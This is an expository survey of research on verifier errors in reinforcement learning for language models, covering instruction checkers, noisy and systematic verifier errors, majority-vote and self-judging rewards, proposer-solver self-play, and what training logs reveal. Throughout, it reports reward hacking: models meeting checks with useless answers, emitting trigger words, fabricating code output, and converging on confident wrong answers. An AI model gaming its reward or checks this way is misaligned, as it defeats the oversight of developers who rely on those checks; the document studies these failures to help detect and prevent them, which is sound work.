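An instruction checker tests whether a response meets a stated condition, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Developers use these checkers in training and in benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Language-model judges scored the model's answer to a request 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No." and the digits 0 to 4. The checker gave this response full credit, but the judges scored it 2 out of 10.

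Yoon and colleagues then trained models on about 95,000 requests with such conditions, rewarding only whether the response met them. They used five setups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On a separate benchmark, the average score for meeting conditions rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality of the responses fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in all five setups.

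Yoon and colleagues tested whether quality fell because responses that meet awkward conditions are bound to be worse. They changed the reward to favour responses that were also reasonably likely under the original model, given the request without the condition. The score for meeting conditions then rose less, to 34.64, but quality stayed at 4.59. On requests where the trained model met a condition that the original had failed to meet, quality fell by 2.05 points with the ordinary reward and by 0.28 with the modified one. Most of the loss therefore came from the ordinary reward, not from the conditions themselves. Another language model scored the quality and can make mistakes, but a fall this large is unlikely to be only a judging error.

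### Random and systematic errors

Zhang's accepted errors did almost no measurable harm, while the instruction checker ruined many answers. The harm depends on how many errors there are and also on whether a model can learn to produce them.

Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time. A right answer then earns a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so right answers still earn more on average. Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer, which at first makes up 20% of the model's wrong answers. The error rate on wrong answers again starts at 20%, but if the model learns to give only that answer, the error rate rises to 100% and the model always gets the full reward.

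*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so their rate stays constant during training. Systematic errors depend on the question and the output, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

Plesner and colleagues make the best case that random errors are tolerable. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, which turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

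(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With 20% noise, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of its usual strength. Only at 50% does it disappear.

Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP with different amounts of this noise. With up to 20% noise, its average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without noise. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. The experiment was too small to rule out larger losses, since the uncertainty range at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so no wrong program earned a reward reliably. They acknowledge that this doesn't represent a verifier that consistently makes the same mistakes.

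They also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in more than one way, but the results show that a realistic verifier can harm training far more than moderate random noise does.

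Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect answer checker. Their models had to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
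| Accepts answers that are close to right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

When the checker wrongly rejected a format, training only slowed, because the models learned to use another one. Wrongly accepting outputs was worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer was earning a reward by about step 50, so training no longer pushed the models to be more exact.

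The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it before an otherwise normal calculation, while those that learned to write "python" produced code they couldn't run and then made up its output. One gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, which is actually 79.637. Every such answer earned a reward, so training replaced correct arithmetic with made-up results.

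The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A checker could accept very few wrong answers at first and still cause a complete collapse. In another comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right value caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, only stopped progress early.

### Gains from random rewards

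Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

The proposed explanation is that GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and this restricts rare tokens more than common ones. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the cap would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but this difference makes training favour what the model already does most.

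This Qwen model's habit was to reason in Python code without running it, and its answers happened to be correct more often when it did. Random rewards raised the share of answers that used such code from 65% to over 90%. Amplifying a bad habit doesn't help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, training also encouraged code that the models couldn't run, but there it destroyed their performance.

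Other researchers dispute how far the result extends. Plesner and colleagues cite a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), who find that noisy rewards do hurt performance. According to Egashira and colleagues, performance collapsed when Zhu and Kang trained on randomised answers. In any case, a higher benchmark score after RLVR does not by itself show that the model learned the right thing from the verifier. A training run with random rewards is a useful comparison.

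### Errors that many prompts share

Systematic errors don't always spread, as Zhang's experiment shows. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that whether an error spreads depends on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. They tested this with a language model that had to solve 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

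In every run, the verifier accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, while in others several problems or all 64 shared the same one.

Sharing matters because all prompts update the same parameters. Suppose the model earns a reward with probability V on every prompt, and a share u of the prompts accept a certain wrong answer. On those prompts, the answer scores 1 and has an advantage of 1 − V, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. On the rest, it scores 0 and has an advantage of −V. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt and each update carries over equally to the others, the average push on it is

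u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

For example, if the model earns a reward 60% of the time (V = 0.6), training discourages a wrong answer that would be rewarded on 30% of prompts and encourages one that would be rewarded on 90%. As V rises, training may stop encouraging the second answer too. Real updates don't carry over this evenly between prompts, so the formula is only a rough guide to whether training encourages or discourages an answer.

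Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When a different wrong answer was rewarded on each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on every problem, the share rose to 16% on average, but the ten runs varied so much that this increase could be chance. With GRPO the increase was clear, at 66 percentage points, and with a simpler training algorithm the model ended up giving only the shared wrong answer. When Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each problem, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

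This may explain why earlier experiments disagree. Each of Zhang's wrong programs passed on only one exercise, while listing trains by name passed on every puzzle and writing "python" passed on every sum. Li and colleagues' explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured this kind of sharing in the larger models. The explanation also doesn't fit perfectly, because the share of accepted errors mostly stayed level in Zhang's runs, while isolated errors became rarer in the tiny model.

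In the last experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) compared two ways of repairing a verifier that accepted two wrong answers for each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed all the problem-specific ones, so both eliminated the same number of accepted errors. After training, the model was right 98.7% of the time when the shared answer had been removed and 90.9% of the time when the problem-specific ones had been. At a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it didn't indicate the lower accuracy. They also prove that even a complete record of training isn't generally enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

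## What happens when a model grades its own work?

A verifier needs something from outside the model, such as a stored answer, a test suite or a formal statement. Many problems have none of these, and writing them by hand is slow. Researchers have therefore tried computing the reward from the model's own outputs. This is called an intrinsic reward, whereas a grounded reward comes from a check outside the model, such as the result of running a program. If intrinsic rewards kept working, a model could keep improving at any problem someone can state.

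### Four ways to do without an answer key

The simplest intrinsic reward is a majority vote. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers each unlabelled question many times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

A second kind of reward measures the model's confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas for it. One multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. Others reward low entropy, which means the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens.

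The model can also act as a judge. It reads a question and a proposed answer, often its own, and accepts or rejects the answer without seeing a reference solution.

In a proposer–solver loop, the model also writes the tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model to propose coding tasks and solve them. It uses code because a computer can run each task, and according to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), running it validates the task and supplies the correct solution. Absolute Zero therefore needs no human data, but its solver's reward is still grounded in the results of running code. R-Zero, a similar system, has no such check. Its solver learns from majority votes, and its proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree.

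Each of these rewards has a sensible motivation, and each gives its highest score to something useless.

| Reward | Why it can work at first | What can score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Wrong answers often scatter, while right ones agree | The same answer to every question |
| Product of token probabilities | Confident answers are more often right | A very short answer |
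| Low average entropy | Confident answers are more often right | Repetitive text |
| The model's own verdict | Checking can be easier than producing | A convincing wrong answer |
| Difficulty of proposed tasks | Hard tasks can teach more than easy ones | A task whose answer nobody can predict |

The second reward favors short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores about 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. When He and colleagues trained a model on this reward, its answers became too brief to be useful. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length, but a model trained that way lowered its average entropy by repeating predictable text.

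### Why the early gains are real

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 26 from 5, 7 and 9. Finding 5 × 7 − 9 takes some trial and error, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. A model that checks answers better than it produces them can improve by learning to produce answers that pass its own checks.

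A majority vote creates a similar gap without any checking. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Among 32 answers, about 13 are right and each wrong answer appears about three times, so the vote is almost always right even though most single answers are wrong. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote is usually wrong and training reinforces the mistake.

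He and colleagues calculate what happens next. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the KL penalty. If training ran until it found the best policy for one round's votes, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 100% as long as every update raises it and the majority answer never changes. They call this sharpening, and it makes a model give its majority answer more often, whether or not that answer is right.

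If training on one question did not affect the others, sharpening could at best make single answers as accurate as the original majority vote. *TTRL* reports results above that limit. This is possible because reasoning improved by training on one question can change the majority answer on another.

### From agreement to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training long enough to see it fail. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, drawing 32 answers per problem, and compared it with a copy that learned from the correct answers. On two of three training sets, the self-trained model matched the copy's best accuracy on new competition problems. On all three, its peak accuracy was about twice that of the starting model.

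The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. At first, the two methods improved at about the same rate. After 400 to 600 steps, the self-trained model peaked at about 75% of the accuracy that training on the real answers eventually reached, and then its accuracy collapsed. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at the same time. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

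Giving the same answer every time is the best possible policy for a majority-vote reward, since identical answers always agree. The collapse came so suddenly because, until a model has a common answer it can give every time, solving problems is the easiest way to make its answers agree.

Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse. The first was to stop training at the peak, which Shafayat and colleagues could locate using real answers to 1% of the DAPO problems. The second was to take the majority votes once, from the starting model, and keep them as a fixed answer key. Training then stayed stable and did about as well as the original method had before it collapsed, because the model could no longer change the key by giving the same answer to every problem. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which allowed three passes through them without reward hacking.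 These problems could be chosen without real answers by taking those with the largest majorities.

Early stopping is probably the most dependable of these, but it requires some answers known to be correct. A fixed answer key keeps all of its original errors, which limits how much the model can improve. With easy problems, the model eventually has nothing left to learn.

### When confidence and correctness part

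He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem. Nearly every run improved and then got worse. Training with the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The researchers' explanation is that intrinsic rewards help when a model's confidence goes with correctness and do harm when it doesn't. To examine this on single problems, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the entropy rewards. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In the examples they show, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two of the other three problems and from right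 to wrong on one.

But sharpening can't fully explain a collapse. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, a model whose votes were right on 40% of problems would end up right on 40%. In several of He and colleagues' runs, almost none of the rewards matched the real answers by the end, so training must have replaced some correct majority answers with wrong ones. Shafayat and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen, because the single answer their model repeated could earn a reward on every problem, like the shared wrong answers in Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment.

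Experiments with different training set sizes support this. He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. It did not collapse with 128 problems or fewer but did with 512 or more, and three repeats at 32 and at 512 problems gave the same results. With 32 problems, the model can learn a separate answer to each. Once all its answers to a problem agree, that problem provides no more training signal. A steady supply of new problems keeps pushing the model toward one answer that works for all of them.

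Majority-vote training may therefore be fairly safe on a small set of test questions, which is how *TTRL* used it. But the gains don't always come from correct votes. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. Training on them still improved the model's results on two other sets of competition problems. As with the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, training may have strengthened habits that happened to be useful elsewhere.

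He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, but their results don't fully support this. In a comparison of four models, a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run, while a Llama model without such training failed by step 40. Across seven models trained under deliberately harsh settings, collapse came after 14 to 195 steps, and models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR, which uses real answers. A developer could use the time to collapse to choose which model to train, since measuring it took less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven with real answers.

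Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of which answer the model prefers, but no evidence that the answer is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a wrong majority caused by bad luck in a small sample from one caused by the model's real preference for a wrong answer. They note in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the second is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such supervision by checking answers with a tool before the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training makes it more common.

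### Judging an answer without a reference

Having a model judge its answers seems safer than having it vote on them, because a judge should easily reject a repeated answer that ignores the question. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning mode when it answered, which kept its accuracy at about 20%.

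After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that now passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answers. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflated acceptance rate came from using the judge's verdict as the reward, not from the training algorithm.

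The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

If a model is right 20% of the time and its judge accepts every right answer and 92% of wrong ones, the judge passes about 94% of all answers, 74 points above the model's actual accuracy. This gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, so it must be small when a model is nearly always right. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test, and the gap after training was only about nine points. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

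Other judges had the same weakness. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, although neither had taken part in the training. A panel that accepted an answer only if three judges from different families agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When such a panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73% by the end, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of them.

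The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou concludes that the proposed answer had anchored the judge. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the proposed one, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it would then accept at most 7% of wrong answers.

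The repair works only if the judge can solve the problem. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge was right 93% of the time and the policy 20%. A model grading its own work would not normally have that advantage. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Even on GSM8K, training on the improved judge's verdicts prevented the inflation but left accuracy about the same.

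A judge that compares an answer with its own answer is also close to a majority vote. If the judge and the policy are the same model, an answer's average reward is the chance that another attempt agrees with it. Majority-vote training lasted for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. Zhou's runs had only two rounds of at most 96 steps each, so they don't show whether the repair would last if the judge kept changing along with the policy.

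Choosing among a model's outputs by the judge's verdict inflates scores even without training. Zhou drew 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked one that the judge accepted. Compared with drawing a single program, this raised the share of chosen programs that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%, but it widened the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate from 20 points to 59. Training doesn't always inflate the score, and with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, it did so in three of five runs.

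### Proposer, solver and filter

In proposer–solver training, the model can corrupt its tasks as well as its answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes of failure by switching the rewards and a task filter on and off. The same 4-billion-parameter model was both proposer and solver.

In each round of the coding experiment:

1. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and states what it thinks the program will print.
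2. A computer runs the program and records the real output.
3. The filter, if it is on, admits the task only if the program runs without failing and prints the same output twice.
4. The solver reads the program and input and predicts the output 16 times.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and GRPO updates the shared model.

A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the real output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic solver earns the share of the 16 answers that agree with its own, so an answer that appears 12 times earns 0.75. The proposer earns more when the solver does badly:

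proposer's reward = 1 − share of eight new attempts that are correct

A grounded proposer checks attempts against the program's real output, while an intrinsic proposer checks them against the output it claimed. Both versions have an obvious exploit. A grounded proposer can earn almost the full reward by writing a program with an unpredictable output, and an intrinsic proposer can earn the full reward by claiming an output that no attempt would match.

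Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a twin task, using a language of 15 operations on two whole numbers. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, x)) gives 4 when x is 2 and y is 1. The model had not seen this language. Every valid expression has exactly one value, so the proposer can't write an ambiguous task. The table gives accuracy on separate test problems.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Coding (about 0.14 at the start) | Twin task (about 0.53 at the start) |
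|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On coding, whatever the rewards, the solver improved in every run with the filter, while its performance fell almost to zero in every run without it. In the second and third rows, the solver received no feedback on whether an answer was right, yet it did nearly as well as the solver that received this feedback.

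Without the filter, the two kinds of solver failed for different reasons. Intrinsic solvers learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps their agreement was almost perfect while their real accuracy was almost zero. Grounded solvers had an accurate reward, but the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on side effects, the way decimals print, or the order in which Python lists a set's items. The recorded output of such a program is partly arbitrary, so the solver learns nothing by matching it.

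The twin task supports this explanation. Solvers with intrinsic rewards still collapsed there, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause of that failure. Solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy because the proposer couldn't write an ambiguous task. The test had only 150 problems, so differences of several points on the twin task could be chance.

### Why a truthful proposer sped up the collapse

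In the unfiltered coding runs, an intrinsic solver reached false agreement sooner when paired with a grounded proposer, which checks the real output, than when paired with an intrinsic one, though both pairs ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this unexpected result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the filter on, the grounded proposer and intrinsic solver reached 0.67.

They explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which can help the solver's answers converge faster. Nothing rewards the solver for converging on correct answers, so faster learning only brings it to the wrong answer sooner. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

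The reward formula suggests another possible reason. A grounded proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver gets wrong, so training pushes it toward those tasks. An intrinsic solver trained on them then reinforces its most common mistake. Pu and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

The paradox may also be specific to coding. On the twin task, the intrinsic solver ended at 0.38 with a grounded proposer and 0.18 with an intrinsic one, so the grounded proposer appears to have helped.

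### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter keeps training stable under every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough to do so without the filter. They recommend that developers work on what enters training before refining how to score it. The table supports this for their coding task.

But the filter runs each program and rejects the task if the program fails or its output changes. The filtered run with two intrinsic rewards therefore still depended on a computer outside the model to ensure that nearly every question had one right answer. The experiment shows that an outside check can work on tasks instead of answers, but it doesn't show that self-play can work without an outside check.

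R-Zero filters its questions without such a check. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assess 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds, and the share that were valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The filter keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, to remove those that are too easy or too hard. Of the questions it kept in the fifth round, only 27.6% were valid. A question with no right answer tends to divide the solver's votes, so it passes the filter as if it were suitably difficult.

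A perfect filter doesn't always prevent collapse either. Shafayat et al. and He et al. trained on problems that people had written and answered, so almost all the tasks were presumably valid, but intrinsic rewards still led to collapse. Pu et al.'s filtered runs may have avoided collapse because predicting a short program's output is easier, because the runs stopped after at most 700 steps, or because the supply of new tasks ran out.

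The grounded solvers on the twin task also limit the claim. They avoided collapse without a filter because every task in that language has one answer, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the environment an implicit filter. This evidence suggests that self-play needs some guarantee that its tasks have right answers, which on many tasks only an explicit filter can provide.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) overstates the finding of *Survive or Collapse*. It reports that training collapses by default when either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails, but the runs in *Survive or Collapse* with a filter and only intrinsic rewards did not collapse.

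Pu and colleagues also tested how strict the filter has to be by letting it admit some tasks it should have rejected. Both roles had intrinsic rewards in these runs.

| Share of bad tasks admitted | Accuracy on the coding task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

A small leak of 5% made the reward less reliable but hardly changed test accuracy. The gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Plesner and colleagues had found that moderate random noise in a verifier does little harm, but their tasks were fixed. In self-play, bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next.

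When the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of bad tasks, accuracy fell to 0.42 by step 450, compared with 0.67 when the filter stayed strict. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that relaxing the filter doesn't help even after the model has stabilised. But a run that let in 5% of bad tasks from the start ended at 0.668, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

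Even with a strict filter, the model eventually stops improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, made slower progress on old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. A looser filter did not help, because most tasks failed a separate requirement that they be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

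*OCNR* attributes other collapses to a related problem, in which the proposer drifts towards familiar tasks and the solver has less and less to learn. It adds a detector that recognises tasks close to earlier ones, so that training can penalise the proposer for repeating them. With the detector, results on mathematics and coding tests kept improving for more rounds. A new task can still be invalid, so a detector like this can't replace the filter.

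More recent systems tend to combine several checks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) verifies the proposer's problems, computes the solver's reward with outside programs, and keeps only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all of eight attempts. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) also filters out invalid problems, and names overspecialising in a narrow range of tasks as the other main risk.

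### Self-checking that works

Self-checking has worked best on problems where the model's checks are already reliable, or where a developer can use outside answers to make them reliable. In an example of the first case, He and colleagues trained models to solve Countdown puzzles, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. At around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the models were exploiting them, but they then recovered, and the models kept getting better at the puzzles. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters went from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

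He et al. class this as an external reward because checking a proposed expression is much easier than finding one. But the model still did the checking, and the weaker of the two models succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request. The Countdown judge could compute the proposed expression directly, while the GSM8K judge in Zhou's experiment had to solve the problem again to find a mistake.

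*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) makes checking a solution easier relative to producing one by showing the model a reference solution. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible proof can often find it by comparing the proof with a correct one. The method uses two copies of the same model as verifiers, only one of which sees the reference solution. It then trains the other copy to write comments like the first's, so that it can check solutions to new problems that have no reference solution.

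In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. With a specially trained verifier, it ended with 27.4% of hard mathematics problems right, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. On the hardest problems in a science test, it got 21.0% right with the trained verifier, 2.1% with the untrained one and 1.5% without any checking. The untrained verifiers' scores kept rising from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

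Wu and Raghunathan then put the verifier inside the training loop. The policy wrote an answer, read the verifier's comments and revised it, but its reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the correct one. First-attempt accuracy on the hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even though ordinary RLVR had stopped helping. In another version, the policy commented on its own work, with no trained verifier and no reference solutions. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% achieved with the trained verifier. Self-criticism did little harm there because it served only as advice, and a misleading comment couldn't earn a reward that depended on the correct answer.

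Written proofs are a harder case, since they often have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to predict these scores and list each proof's flaws. The first version had a loophole. It could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, again on experts' scores, to decide whether the flaws were real. (Judges that stay separate from the policy have problems of their own.)

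They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. The new reward was

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it grades the proof as worthless for the right reasons, and 0 if it grades the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so honest grading raises the reward, but solving the problem raises it much more.

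As the writer improved, its new proofs exposed mistakes that the verifier missed, and these proofs became training data for the next verifier. The results of AlphaZero's finished games correct its value estimates in a similar way, but correcting the verifier requires judging each proof. At first, experts judged the proofs with the verifier's help. In the last two rounds, the system labelled proofs automatically. It analysed each proof many times, checked whether the reported flaws were real, and gave full marks only when it found no real flaw. It sent uncertain cases to experts or left them out of the data.

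With heavy search, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's grading of its own work. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the system first learned from expert labels and ran without them for only two rounds.

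## Can a training run reveal that its reward is being gamed?

A developer who trains a model against a verifier can log every prompt, output and verdict. The log shows whether the reward is rising, but not how many of the accepted outputs are right, which the developer would need to know to tell learning from gaming. Moya, Thornley and Lin's work on verifier errors is the most complete account so far of what such a log can reveal.

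### Rising reward and falling correctness

Moya and colleagues track two numbers. The acceptance rate p is the probability that the verifier accepts an output. It equals the average reward if accepted outputs earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0. The error share q is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. It follows that

correct outputs = p × (1 − q)

accepted errors = p × q

Suppose the share of outputs accepted, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, q, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward rises, but accepted correct outputs fall from 0.45 to 0.40 of the total and accepted errors rise from 0.05 to 0.40. If q had stayed at 0.1, accepted correct outputs would have risen to 0.72. The developer would have seen the same reward in both cases, because the reward depends only on p.

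Correct outputs fall whenever

p × growth rate of q > (1 − q) × growth rate of p

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs. If p and q both rise steadily in the example, the left side starts at 0.20 and the right side at 0.27, so the share of correct outputs rises at first. It peaks at about 0.46 when the two sides become equal, a little under a third of the way through the run, and then falls. By the end, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.15. A developer who checked correctness only early in the run would have concluded that training was working.

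### What makes the error share grow

An update can affect right answers, accepted errors and rejected outputs differently. For each group, there is a direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If we call these directions s_right, s_error and s_rejected, the error share q grows exactly when

(s_error − s_right) · (s_right − s_rejected) + q × |s_error − s_right|² > 0

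The dot marks a dot product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other.

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, comes from errors that already earn rewards. These errors affect each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The term is never negative and grows with q, so errors can speed up their own growth.

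The first term, leakage, is positive when changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour errors over right answers. For example, a coding model might learn to handle the inputs that appear in the tests. This makes right programs more common, but it could make programs that handle only those inputs more common still. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task favours right answers over errors.

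Moya and colleagues tested the condition on an artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. In one version, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the error share q should grow at first only if it starts above 0.25.

| Starting q | Leakage + hack bias | Correct outputs as the reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
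| 0.3 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |

They then kept the starting q at 0.3 and changed only the rejected answers, which changed the leakage. Correct outputs soon began to fall with leakage at +1, but rose throughout with leakage at −3. Two runs that start with the same acceptance rate and error share can therefore have opposite outcomes. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a verifier's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training will go.

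### Three limits of the training record

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer could not work out q from the log, even if it recorded every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step.

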